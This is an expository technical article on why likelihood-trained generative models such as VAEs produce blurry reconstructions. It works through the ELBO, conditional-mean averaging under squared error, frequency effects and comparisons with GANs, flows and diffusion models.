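# Blurry reconstructions in likelihood-based generative models, and what reconstruction quality says about embeddings

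## What are embeddings, reconstructions and likelihood-based autoencoders?

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that compress data and then restore it. The encoder maps an input, such as a photograph, to a much shorter list of numbers called the embedding or latent code. The decoder maps the embedding back to an output of the input's original size, called the reconstruction. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstruction resembles the input. It requires no labels, because each input is its own target. Some researchers use the decoder to make new images, while others discard it after training and use the embeddings as compact descriptions of the data for search or classification.

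Nobody can judge an embedding, which might be a list of 64 numbers, by looking at it. People therefore look at the reconstruction instead, and take a sharp picture as a sign of a rich embedding and a blurry one as a sign of a poor embedding. The variational autoencoder (VAE), the best-known autoencoder that learns by maximising a likelihood, is notorious for blurry reconstructions, so by this reasoning its embeddings should be poor.

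### One image, there and back

As a small example, the online tutorial *Variational Auto-Encoders* trains a VAE on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Each portrait is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. The encoder cuts the portrait into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, processes them with a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and outputs an embedding of 64 numbers, 192 times fewer than in the portrait. A second transformer, the decoder, turns those 64 numbers back into a portrait.

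After 100,000 training steps, the reconstructions keep the general features of each face but are quite blurry. Their mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values in the input and the reconstruction, is about 0.026 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a typical value is off by about 0.16. The reconstructions alone aren't enough to tell whether the embedding lacks the fine detail or the decoder failed to reproduce it.

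### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder cannot reliably make new images, because nothing in its training organises the space of codes. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a code picked at random usually decodes to a meaningless picture. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) addresses this by turning the autoencoder into a probability model. In this model, every image $x$ arises in two steps. First, a random code $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian. Then an image is drawn from a distribution $p(x|z)$, which the decoder defines. The decoder network outputs the parameters of this distribution over images, and the picture shown as "the reconstruction" is normally the distribution's mean.

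The likelihood of an image is the density that the model assigns to it when all possible codes count:

$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

Maximum-likelihood training would raise this quantity for the training images, but the integral can't be computed when the decoder is a neural network, so the model also uses an encoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$. In the standard version, this is a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. During training, the code is a random draw, $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. This form lets the training signal pass back through the draw to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was sufficient if the batches were large enough (they used 100 images). After training, the tutorial's code drops the noise and uses $\mu$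 as the embedding.

The encoder makes the following objective computable:

$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is zero when they coincide and otherwise positive. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, and the name follows from an exact identity:

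$$\log p(x) = \text{ELBO}(x) + \text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

Here $p(z|x)$ is the distribution over codes given the image, which follows from the decoder and prior by Bayes' rule. The last term cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood.

The first term of the ELBO, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the decoder makes the original image, given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution for that image. Its negative is called the distortion. Maximising the reconstruction term favours codes that specify the image precisely.

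The second term penalizes the encoder for departing from the prior. If the encoder returned the prior for every image, the divergence would be zero and the code would carry no information about the input. For Gaussians, each coordinate adds $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2)$ to the divergence. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, which is far from the centre and precise, adds about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Making a coordinate that informative raises the ELBO only if the reconstruction term improves by more than this. The average of the divergence over the data is the rate, an upper bound on the information that the code carries about the input, and the average ELBO is minus the distortion minus the rate.

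### From a Gaussian decoder to squared error

For binary data Kingma and Welling gave the decoder a Bernoulli distribution, that is, a probability of being on for each pixel. For real-valued data they used a Gaussian. Suppose that the decoder's Gaussian has mean $\hat{x}(z)$ and the same fixed variance $\sigma_x^2$ for all $n$ pixel values. Taking the logarithm of its density gives

$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{\|x-\hat{x}(z)\|^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_x^2)$$

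The second part does not depend on the networks at all. What remains is the squared error between input and reconstruction, with a constant in front. Maximising the ELBO therefore means minimising

$$\|x-\hat{x}(z)\|^2 + 2\sigma_x^2\,\text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over the encoder's random codes. The innocent-looking variance turns out to set the exchange rate between accuracy and information. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, put the same point in terms of the β-VAE, a variant that multiplies the divergence by a chosen weight β: a fixed variance $C$ with weight β gives the same training as a fixed variance $\beta C$ with no weight.

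In practice, people often give little thought to how reconstruction error is weighted against the divergence. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, report that implementations usually fix the variance near 1, and think this likely contributes to the blur. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1 covers the whole range from black to white, so even a gross error adds little to the loss compared with the divergence. The tutorial's decoder is more flexible because it learns a standard deviation for each pixel value, but the code also multiplies the divergence by 100, which probably partly explains its blurred faces. Squared error is a further complication because, when a code leaves the image uncertain, the output that minimises the error is the conditional mean, an average of all the inputs compatible with that code.

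### Blurred reconstructions and blurred samples

A VAE can reconstruct a real image by passing it through the encoder and then the decoder, or generate a sample by decoding a random code drawn from the prior. A sample has no original to compare it with. Both reconstructions and samples are blurry in the tutorial, and complaints about "blurry VAEs" often don't distinguish between them.

Two models that Kim and Lee trained on CelebA, a large set of celebrity faces, show that a model's reconstructions and samples can differ in quality. The first model had a fixed decoder variance and a β of 10. Its reconstructions were blurred, and its samples were of similar quality. The second had a learned variance and a β of 1. It reconstructed faces fairly clearly, but its samples were blurred and unrealistic. Kim and Lee attribute the poor reconstructions mainly to a choice of decoder distribution that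 fits the data poorly, and the poor samples mainly to a mismatch between the codes the encoder produces and those drawn from the prior.

*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this mismatch as the hole problem. Averaging the encoder's distributions over the whole dataset gives the aggregate posterior, which is the distribution of codes the decoder is trained on. The prior may put a lot of probability in regions that the aggregate posterior hardly covers. Codes sampled from the prior then often fall in these holes, where the decoder has had almost no training. Reconstructions avoid the holes because their codes come from the encoder.

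Samples can therefore improve while every embedding stays the same. In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary VAE and then fit a more flexible prior to its codes. Encoding and decoding an image does not involve the prior, so the reconstructions do not change. Dai and Wipf had earlier obtained sharper samples in a similar way, by training a second, smaller VAE on the codes of the first. A blurry sample is weak evidence about the embedding of any actual image, because only the reconstruction is decoded from that embedding.

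### How researchers measure the result

The simplest measure is the mean squared error from the portrait example. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts this error on a logarithmic scale. It is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the squared maximum pixel value divided by the mean squared error. A higher PSNR is better, and the tutorial's error of 0.026 corresponds to about 15.9 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. *FeaTok* (2026) observes that PSNR and SSIM penalise small shifts of texture that people barely notice. Both also agree poorly with human judgement. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is meant to improve on them. It is computed by feeding both images to a pretrained vision network, such as the image classifier VGG in *ChannelTok*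 (2026), and measuring the distance between the resulting activations. Despite the word "similarity", a lower LPIPS is better.

All of these metrics compare a reconstruction with its own input, and evaluations such as the one in *LoopVAE* (2026) average the scores over many pairs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead compares two sets of images. It is the distance between two Gaussians, each fitted to the features that the Inception classifier extracts from one of the sets, so lower is better. The FID is called rFID when the second set consists of reconstructions, and gFID when it consists of newly generated images, typically 50,000.

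PSNR compares each reconstruction with its original, while rFID compares the two sets of images as a whole. If a model's reconstructions were shuffled so that each portrait was paired with another person's face, the PSNR would fall sharply but the rFID would stay the same. A good rFID therefore shows that the reconstructions look like real images as a collection, but doesn't show whether each one resembles its original. The gFID can change even when the encoder and decoder stay the same. With their new prior and a resampling step, Dutta and colleagues reached a gFID of 35.90 on CelebA faces, compared with 48.73 for a plain VAE.

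None of these measures examines the embedding directly. Researchers usually do that with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained on embeddings from a frozen encoder to predict some property of the input, such as whether the person in a portrait wears glasses. They report the probe's accuracy on images that were not used to train it. They keep the probe simple so that its success depends largely on the embedding, since a deep network might itself do much of the processing needed to predict the property.

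### Three questions about an embedding

When Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE, they described it as well known that the reconstruction criterion alone is not enough for learning useful representations. One reason, given by Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, is that rate and distortion concern how much information the embedding holds, not what that information is or what form it takes.

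They illustrate this with an imagined pair of models. One has the higher rate and the lower distortion; its embedding records where the objects in a scene are, and its decoder supplies what they look like. The other reconstructs blurrily, but its embedding is more informative about which objects are present. For classifying images the blurry model is the better one. For locating objects the ranking reverses. The example is hypothetical and so proves nothing about how often real models behave this way, but it is enough to show that "does the embedding capture the image?" is too coarse a question. It splits into three:

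1. Is information about the input present in the embedding? It is present if some reader, however elaborate, could recover it.
2. Can a simple reader get it out? Imagine an embedding with two coordinates that have the same sign exactly when the person wears glasses. The information is all there, but no straight line separates the two groups, and a linear probe will do badly.
3. Is it the information that a task needs? An embedding may preserve the wallpaper behind a face down to the last stripe and still be of little help in recognising the person.

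## Why does a variational autoencoder return a blurred average?

A decoder's only input is the code, so when two portraits have the same code, it returns the same picture for both. The picture that minimizes squared error is their average, and the average of several slightly different faces looks like a single face out of focus. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) both attribute the blur to this kind of averaging. The blur requires both a code that fits more than one image and a loss that compares pixels one at a time.

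### How images come to share a code

With unlimited precision, 64 numbers could in principle give every portrait ever taken its own code. A VAE's codes are much less precise because the encoder samples them at random, and the samples for two similar portraits can overlap.

Suppose two equally common images are encoded along a single coordinate, with means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A code of 0 could have come from either image, but the first image's density there is about 7.4 times the second's, so there is an 88% chance that it came from the first. At a code of 0.5, the two images are equally likely. If the standard deviation were 0.1, a code of 0 would be practically certain to have come from the first image.

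An encoder with smaller standard deviations or more widely spaced means would avoid the overlap, but both changes raise the divergence from the prior. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *AVAE*, split the average divergence into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \text{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information, the amount of information the code contains about the image, and $q(z)$ is the aggregate posterior. Neither term can be negative, so the rate is an upper bound on the mutual information.

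Plumerault and colleagues also argue that some blur would remain even without this penalty. Each strand of hair can lie in many positions, more or less independently of the others, so the number of possible arrangements multiplies with each strand. A decoder would need enormous capacity to map short codes to all of them. Wood grain and ocean waves pose the same problem. This argument, which they don't support with an experiment, implies that a plain autoencoder should blur hair too.

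### The average minimises squared error

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models*, proved what the best decoder does with an ambiguous code. Hold the encoder fixed and pick one code $z$. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the images that could have produced it:

$$q(x|z) = \frac{q(z|x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)}{q(z)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images. Let $m(z)$ be the mean of $q(x|z)$, which is the conditional mean, and let $c$ be any picture that the decoder might return. Writing $x - c$ as $(x - m) + (m - c)$ and expanding the square gives

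$$\mathbb{E}\|x-c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2 + \|m-c\|^2$$

The cross term vanishes because $x - m$ averages to zero. Only the last term depends on the decoder's choice, and it is zero when $c = m$. The conditional mean is therefore the best possible reconstruction. The error that remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2 = \sum_i \text{Var}(x_i|z)$$

which is the sum of the variances of the individual pixels among the images that fit the code.

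A sufficiently flexible decoder can apply this rule to every code separately. The divergence term changes nothing here, since it involves the encoder and the prior but not the decoder's output. For a set of training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Lai and colleagues write the same optimum as a weighted average:

$$\hat{x}^*(z) = \frac{\sum_j q(z|x_j)\,x_j}{\sum_j q(z|x_j)}$$

In the example with two images, the best reconstruction at a code of 0 is 88% of the first image plus 12% of the second, so the first looks clear and the second shows faintly over it. At a code of 0.5, the reconstruction is an equal mix of the two. When it averages thousands of neighbouring portraits, no single portrait is visible, and the result is a smooth blur.

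Real decoders fall short of this optimum by $\|m-c\|^2$, so the measured error is at least as large as the variance that remains once the code is known. The CelebA-HQ tutorial model had a mean squared error of 0.026, so this remaining variance averages at most 0.026 per pixel value.

### Two pixels and an edge

Suppose images have only two pixels, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely given the code. If the decoder returns $(1,0)$, the squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. If it returns the grey image $(0.5, 0.5)$, each pixel is always off by 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.5. The grey image has half the average loss of a sharp guess, even though it never occurs in the data.

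The factor of two is general. If a decoder returned a realistic image drawn at random from $q(x|z)$, that image and the original would vary independently around the same mean, with the same variances. The expected squared error would therefore be twice the sum of the variances, a loss of 3 decibels in PSNR compared with returning the mean. Training with squared error thus favours a brown smear over plausible invented hair.

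*Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) reports the same blur in a network with no encoder noise and no prior. The network was trained to predict the next frames of a video from the previous ones. When two continuations are equally likely, squared error is smallest for the average of the two, even if that average is itself very improbable. The predictions became blurrier further into the future, where more continuations are possible. In moving parts of the picture, the PSNR fell from 27.6 decibels for the first predicted frame to 22.5 for the second. Some of that drop probably occurred because the network made its second prediction from its own imperfect first one.

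Blur over a wider area works in the same way. Plumerault and colleagues consider an image that is black to the left of a vertical edge and white to the right. The code $z$ gives the position of the edge, but only up to Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A pixel at position $s$ is white if the edge lies to its left, so its conditional mean is the probability of that event:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pixel}(s)\,|\,z] = \tfrac12\left(1+\text{erf}\left(\frac{s-z}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right)$$

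The function erf is the error function, which here gives the S-shaped curve of cumulative Gaussian probability. The reconstruction has a smooth ramp, although every possible original has a sharp edge. With an uncertainty of 3 pixels, brightness rises from 0.02 six pixels left of $z$ to 0.16 three pixels left, 0.5 at $z$, 0.84 three pixels right and 0.98 six pixels right.

Adding up the variances along one row of pixels gives an expected squared error of about $0.56\sigma$. A sharp edge at the most likely position would have an error of about $0.80\sigma$, or 41% more. Halving $\sigma$ would halve both the width of the ramp and its error, but it would add roughly one bit to the divergence, because the Gaussian formula includes the logarithm of the standard deviation.

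Uncertainty about an object's position need not lead to blur under a different loss. *Comparing Correspondences (2021)* sets up a prediction task in which an object's position is uncertain, and uses a loss that first matches the parts of the predicted frame to the parts of the true one. The best prediction under this loss is a crisp object in the middle of the possible positions. The loss penalizes a slightly misplaced object only a little, whereas a pixel-by-pixel loss penalizes the displacement twice, where the object is missing and where it should not be.

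Replacing squared error with absolute error is a smaller change. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the best value for a pixel is then the median of its possible values, which weakens the averaging without removing it. In the two-pixel example, grey and a sharp guess now have the same expected error. For the uncertain edge, the median is a sharp edge. Thin structures, however, can disappear. If a hair one pixel wide is equally likely to lie in any of ten positions, each position is empty nine times out of ten, so the median picture contains no hair.

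Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023), in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, trained VAEs on CelebA with absolute error and with squared error. Absolute error gave a higher PSNR (22.68 decibels against 22.51) but a slightly worse LPIPS (0.176 against 0.166). These differences are small compared with the variation between images, and they give no reason to expect sharper faces from switching to absolute error alone.

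### Fuzzy digits where the variance is high

If the explanation is right, blur should be worst where the images that share a code differ most. Zhao and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a VAE with a Gaussian decoder and a two-number code, so that they could plot the code space in two dimensions. They coloured each point by the sum of the pixel variances in $q(x|z)$ and overlaid the digits that the decoder produced from those points. The digits were fuzzy where the variance was high and mostly well formed where it was low.

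The comparison is by eye, without a numerical measure of sharpness, and practical VAEs use far more than two coordinates. Still, the loss function and the decoder were the same across the whole map, so neither can by itself explain why some digits were clear and others were not. Bredell and colleagues found similar variation with faces. For each image, they estimated the blur that would turn the original into the VAE's reconstruction, and the estimates differed across their four example images.

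A longer code should then help. Zhao and colleagues prove that adding a further code $z'$ to an existing code $z$ cannot raise the variance of any pixel on average:

$$\text{Var}(x_i|z) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\text{Var}(x_i|z,z')\big]$$

The new code can raise a pixel's variance for some images, though not on average. Suppose a pixel is dark in 99% of the images that fit the old code, which gives it a variance of about 0.01. If the new code reveals that this image belongs to a rare group in which the pixel is dark only half the time, the variance rises to 0.25. Such cases are rare enough that reductions in variance for other images at least balance the increases.

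To test the idea on harder images, Zhao and colleagues built a sequential VAE. At each step, an encoder extracts another code from the original image, and a decoder combines that code with the picture from the previous step. They trained the model on CelebA faces and on bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scenes, using squared error as the pixel loss throughout. The images grew sharper from step to step. This shows that a model trained with squared error can produce sharp pictures, though the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the code, because every step also adds another pass through a network. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the blur comes from the way a VAE approximates maximum likelihood, not from maximum likelihood itself, but other researchers dispute this.

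### Why fine detail goes first

A VAE's reconstruction of a face usually keeps the outline but loses the eyelashes and pores. The edge example suggests why. For a given uncertainty about position, the expected squared error is proportional to the length of the edge and to the square of its contrast. Suppose the outline of a head is 60 pixels long with full contrast between black and white, and a wrinkle is 5 pixels long with a contrast of 0.2. The outline's error is then $60/(5 \times 0.04) = 300$ times as large. Halving the uncertainty takes about one bit in either case, so a bit of information about the outline reduces the squared error 300 times as much as a bit about the wrinkle. A limited code that minimises the loss will therefore describe outlines first.

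Bredell and colleagues make the argument for whole images in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes of brightness across the picture, and high frequencies are rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, as in hair or fabric. By Parseval's identity, the squared error summed over pixels equals the squared error summed over frequencies, apart from a constant that depends on convention. Squared error thus weights every frequency equally, but the power of natural images falls roughly as one over the frequency squared.

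In a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, frequencies run from 1 to about 32 cycles across the image, which is five doublings. Each doubling contains four times as many wave patterns as the one below it, but each pattern has about a quarter of the power, so every doubling has about the same total power. The highest doubling, from 16 to 32 cycles, therefore contains three quarters of the patterns but only about a fifth of the power. A code that omitted it would leave out most of the numbers needed to describe the image exactly, with only a modest increase in squared error.

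A blurred copy loses just this part of the image. If $X(\omega)$ is the strength of the original at frequency $\omega$, blurring multiplies it by a factor $K(\omega)$, which is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones. The error at each frequency is

$$E(\omega) = X(\omega)\,\big(1-K(\omega)\big)$$

Squared error does not penalise blur heavily, because the factor $1-K(\omega)$ is largest at high frequencies, where $X(\omega)$ is small. Bredell and colleagues also say that low-frequency errors dominate the reconstruction term. This is plausible for a model that makes errors of every kind, but a pure blur barely changes the lowest frequencies.

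Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching*, studied a different kind of model, the flow model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. They trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a weighted squared error on pixels. At the highest frequencies, its generated images had nearly 60% less power than real photographs. In a smaller experiment on synthetic images with just two frequencies, the network learned the low one quickly but never properly learned the high one.

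A flow model does not compress each image into a short code, and with perfect training it would reproduce the right power at every frequency. Its missing detail therefore cannot be caused by different images sharing a code. Degeorge and colleagues attribute it to low-frequency errors dominating the loss and to the known tendency of neural networks to learn slow variations before fast ones. Both could also make a VAE's reconstructions blurrier than the conditional mean, in which case the code may still contain some of the detail missing from the reconstruction.

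### Noise instead of blur

A picture drawn at random from the decoder's distribution looks quite different from the blurred mean. Zhao and colleagues worked out the case of a decoder that treats pixels as discrete and, given the code, independent of one another. The best such decoder has

$$p(x_i|z) = q(x_i|z) \quad \text{for every pixel } i$$

Each pixel's probabilities are exactly right. What the decoder lacks is any knowledge of how the pixels go together.

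In the two-pixel example, this decoder gives each pixel a probability of one half of being white. Independent draws produce $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often, but the last two never occur in the data. The decoder assigns each real image a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39 nats, whereas a model in which the two pixels are always opposite would assign 1/2, for a loss of 0.69. In the uncertain-edge example, drawing each pixel independently as black or white turns the ramp into a band of speckle. Showing the probabilities for the same code as shades of grey gives a smooth ramp.

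Gaussian decoders have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues treat squared error as a Gaussian with variance 1/2. A draw from it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 to every pixel, which would obscure most pictures when black is 0 and white is 1. In *Structured Uncertainty in the Observation Space of Variational Autoencoders*, Langley, Monteiro and colleagues (2022) observe that practitioners avoid this noise by using the distribution to compute the loss and then showing only its mean.

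Lucas and Verbeek (2017), in *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders*, consider a picture of a dog and copies of it that are shifted by a pixel or two, or slightly lighter. If the code doesn't record these small differences, the mean of the decoder's output distribution blurs the copies together, and a random draw from it turns the differences into unrealistic pixel noise. If the code does record them, it mixes these trivial details with information about the dog.

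Langley and colleagues tried a Gaussian decoder that outputs a mean picture and a compact description of the covariances between all pixels. In the two-pixel example, its Gaussian would have the correct negative covariance, so one pixel would brighten whenever the other darkened, but many draws would still be greyish. They compared this model with a β-VAE that had independent pixels, on CelebA faces and on brain scans. Although both models had codes of 128 numbers and the same divergence target on each dataset, draws from the β-VAE showed speckle around the mean, while draws from the new model differed from the mean in coherent ways. The new model's mean pictures also varied less, which suggested to Langley and colleagues that its code had less variation to account for.

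Other decoders can produce one of the likely images instead of their average. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models (2025)* contrasts the conditional mean, which lies between the likely images, with the output of a diffusion decoder, which gradually turns random noise into a single image. An autoregressive decoder, the kind that Lucas and Verbeek add to a VAE, samples pixels one at a time, each based on the earlier ones. In the two-pixel example, it would choose the first pixel at random and make the second its opposite, so every reconstruction would be sharp, but half would show the wrong image.

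## Is maximum likelihood itself to blame for the blur?

Squared error follows from a Gaussian likelihood, so blaming squared error for blur can easily lead to blaming maximum likelihood as a whole. For some years, researchers commonly attributed the blur of VAEs to maximum likelihood training, and the sharpness of generative adversarial networks (GANs), their main rivals at the time, to the lack of it. Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors of GANs, writes in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that he used to hold this view, and explains why he gave it up.

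### An uneven penalty

Maximising the average log-likelihood of the data is the same as minimising

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_{\text{model}}(x)\big]$$

because the first logarithm does not depend on the model. The average runs over real images only. A real image with almost no density under the model adds an enormous term. An unreal picture adds no term at all, and its only cost is that the probability spent on it is missing elsewhere.

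Suppose a model matches the distribution of real images except that one in ten of its samples is unreal. Its density for every real image is then 0.9 times what it should be, and the divergence is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11 nats. Suppose instead that the model produces nothing unreal but gives a tenth of the real images a density a million times too low. The divergence is then about 1.3 nats, twelve times as large, and it would be infinite if the model excluded those images altogether. A model that cannot match the data exactly therefore has a lower divergence if it covers all the data and produces some unreal images than if it leaves some of the data out.

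*Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the simplest case, a single Gaussian fitted to data with several clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit matches the mean and variance of the data. If half the data lie around −3 and half around 3, each half with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted Gaussian peaks at 0 and has a standard deviation of about 3. About 38% of its samples fall between −1.5 and 1.5, a region that holds about 0.1% of the data. The reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, averages over the model's own samples, so it heavily penalises unrealistic ones. The Gaussian that minimises it covers one cluster and misses the other. If points between the clusters represent pictures halfway between real ones, maximum likelihood produces blends, while the reverse divergence produces clear pictures with little variety.

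*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) applies this argument to the VAE. When the generative model cannot fit the data perfectly, it ends up with a larger variance than the data. Xu, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Variational Autoencoders*, give the same explanation and also blame the Gaussian decoder.

Both divergences are zero only when the model's distribution matches the data distribution, so a flexible enough model with enough data would reach the same solution under either. The direction of the divergence determines what kind of mistake a limited model makes, but not how limited the model is.

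### Changing the divergence and keeping the network

A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to fool the discriminator. In theory, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and behaves somewhat more like the reverse divergence than maximum likelihood does. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) showed how to change the discriminator's loss so that the same procedure minimises an estimate of other divergences, including the one that maximum likelihood minimises.

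Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka trained one generator architecture on 168,103 LSUN photographs of classrooms, at 96 by 96 pixels, with three objectives: the original GAN objective, the maximum-likelihood divergence and the squared Hellinger distance. They judged the samples equally realistic. Goodfellow took such results as evidence that the choice of divergence does not explain why GAN samples are sharp. He also noted that GANs often produce fewer kinds of image than their capacity would allow, which even minimising the reverse divergence would not explain. He tentatively suggested that the sharpness comes from the family of models instead. With part of its random input fixed, a GAN can still produce a complicated distribution of images, whereas the usual VAE decoder adds independent Gaussian noise to a single picture.

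The classroom comparison is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. It rests on 16 published samples per objective, and it leaves out the reverse divergence, which Nowozin and colleagues tried only on handwritten digits and a toy problem. Also, a generator with a short random input and no added noise can produce only images on a thin surface in the space of all images. Real photographs off that surface have zero density, so the true divergence is infinite. The training lowered a discriminator's estimate of it, and samples from a model chosen by exact likelihood might look different.

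Nowozin and colleagues concluded, however, that the choice of divergence has a strong influence when the model cannot represent the data. When they fitted one Gaussian to a mixture, the best standard deviation was 1.83 for the maximum-likelihood divergence and 1.63 for the reverse one.

More recent work defends the older explanation on this ground. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, argue that maximum likelihood makes a model of limited capacity spread its probability too thinly. Their method trains an already trained model further, so that the ratio of its likelihood to that of a frozen copy separates real images from the copy's samples. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, this lowered a diffusion model's gFID from 1.96 to 1.26 without changing the network or the sampling procedure. That is better evidence for the older explanation than anything in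 the toy examples. But FID does not measure blur specifically, and a model that starts at 1.96 was hardly producing images as blurry as a VAE's.

### Sharp pictures from other likelihood models

If maximum likelihood were enough to cause blur, other models trained by it should blur too. Autoregressive models are an easy test because they have no latent code and their likelihood is exact. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), a network predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and training minimises only the negative log-likelihood. Each prediction gives a probability for every possible pixel value. These probabilities can have two peaks with a gap between them, and sampling then picks a value from one peak instead of the average.

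*Discrete Diffusion Playground* (2026) compares autoregressive models with masked diffusion models, which generate data by filling in hidden parts, on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. At about a million parameters, the autoregressive models gave sharper samples and put less probability between the clusters. Masked diffusion models normally train on a bound on the likelihood, so models trained with the same direction of divergence can still put quite different amounts of probability between clusters. The evidence is less clear for large images, because many autoregressive image models predict the codes of a separate autoencoder, and the sharpness of the final picture depends partly on its decoder.

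Normalising flows remove still more of the VAE's approximations. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps each image to a code of the same size, with

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $p_z$ is the density of the codes and the last term corrects for how much the network stretches space around the image. No two images share a code and there is no bound, so bad samples must come from likelihood training or from the limits of the network.

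Flows trained by exact maximum likelihood can produce detailed pictures, but their best results have also relied on other techniques. Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024), in *Jet*, recall that flows fell out of favour because their samples could not compete with those of other models, and acknowledge that their own improved flow still trailed the best. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) reports the first likelihood below 3 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. (Bits per dimension are the negative log-likelihood in bits, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower is better.) Good samples also depended on adding noise to the training images, removing it from the generated ones and using guidance, which steers samples towards more typical images. *STARFlow* (2025) generates high-resolution pictures from text after exact maximum-likelihood training,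 but it also relies on guidance and works on the codes of a pretrained autoencoder.

Hierarchical VAEs stay closest to the original model, keeping the lower bound but spreading the code over many layers or steps. Shirvani describes an early example, DRAW. Its objective subtracts one divergence per step from the log-likelihood, and its pictures become sharper as the steps proceed. The sequential VAE of Zhao and colleagues sharpens its pictures in the same way. Its first generated picture is what an ordinary VAE of the same architecture would produce, so the two approaches can be compared within one model.

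### How diffusion models turn blurry guesses into sharp samples

A diffusion model can be seen as a hierarchical VAE whose encoder needs no training. The encoder adds Gaussian noise to an image in many steps until almost nothing of the image is left, and a network learns to reverse these steps. In *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) write the bound on the likelihood as a prior term, a reconstruction term and a sum of squared denoising errors.

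Because the network is trained on squared error, its best output for a very noisy image is again the conditional mean, a blurry average of all the clean images that could have produced it. The final samples are sharp because a sampler with enough steps continues past that estimate.

The two-pixel images from the previous section can illustrate the process. Let $s=1$ stand for $(1,0)$ and $s=-1$ for $(0,1)$, and let the noisy version be $y = s + \sigma\varepsilon$. By Bayes' rule, the conditional mean of $s$ given $y$ is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. If sampling starts at $\sigma=3$ with $y=1.5$, this mean is 0.17, which corresponds to a left pixel of 0.58 and a right pixel of 0.42, almost uniform grey.

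The sampler now halves the noise instead of removing it all. It moves $y$ halfway towards the guess, to 0.83, and sets $\sigma$ to 1.5. With less noise, the same formula gives a left pixel of 0.68. Another halving gives 0.89, and a third gives 1.00. The result is $(1,0)$, a sharp image. Starting at $y=-1.5$ would have led to $(0,1)$ by symmetry.

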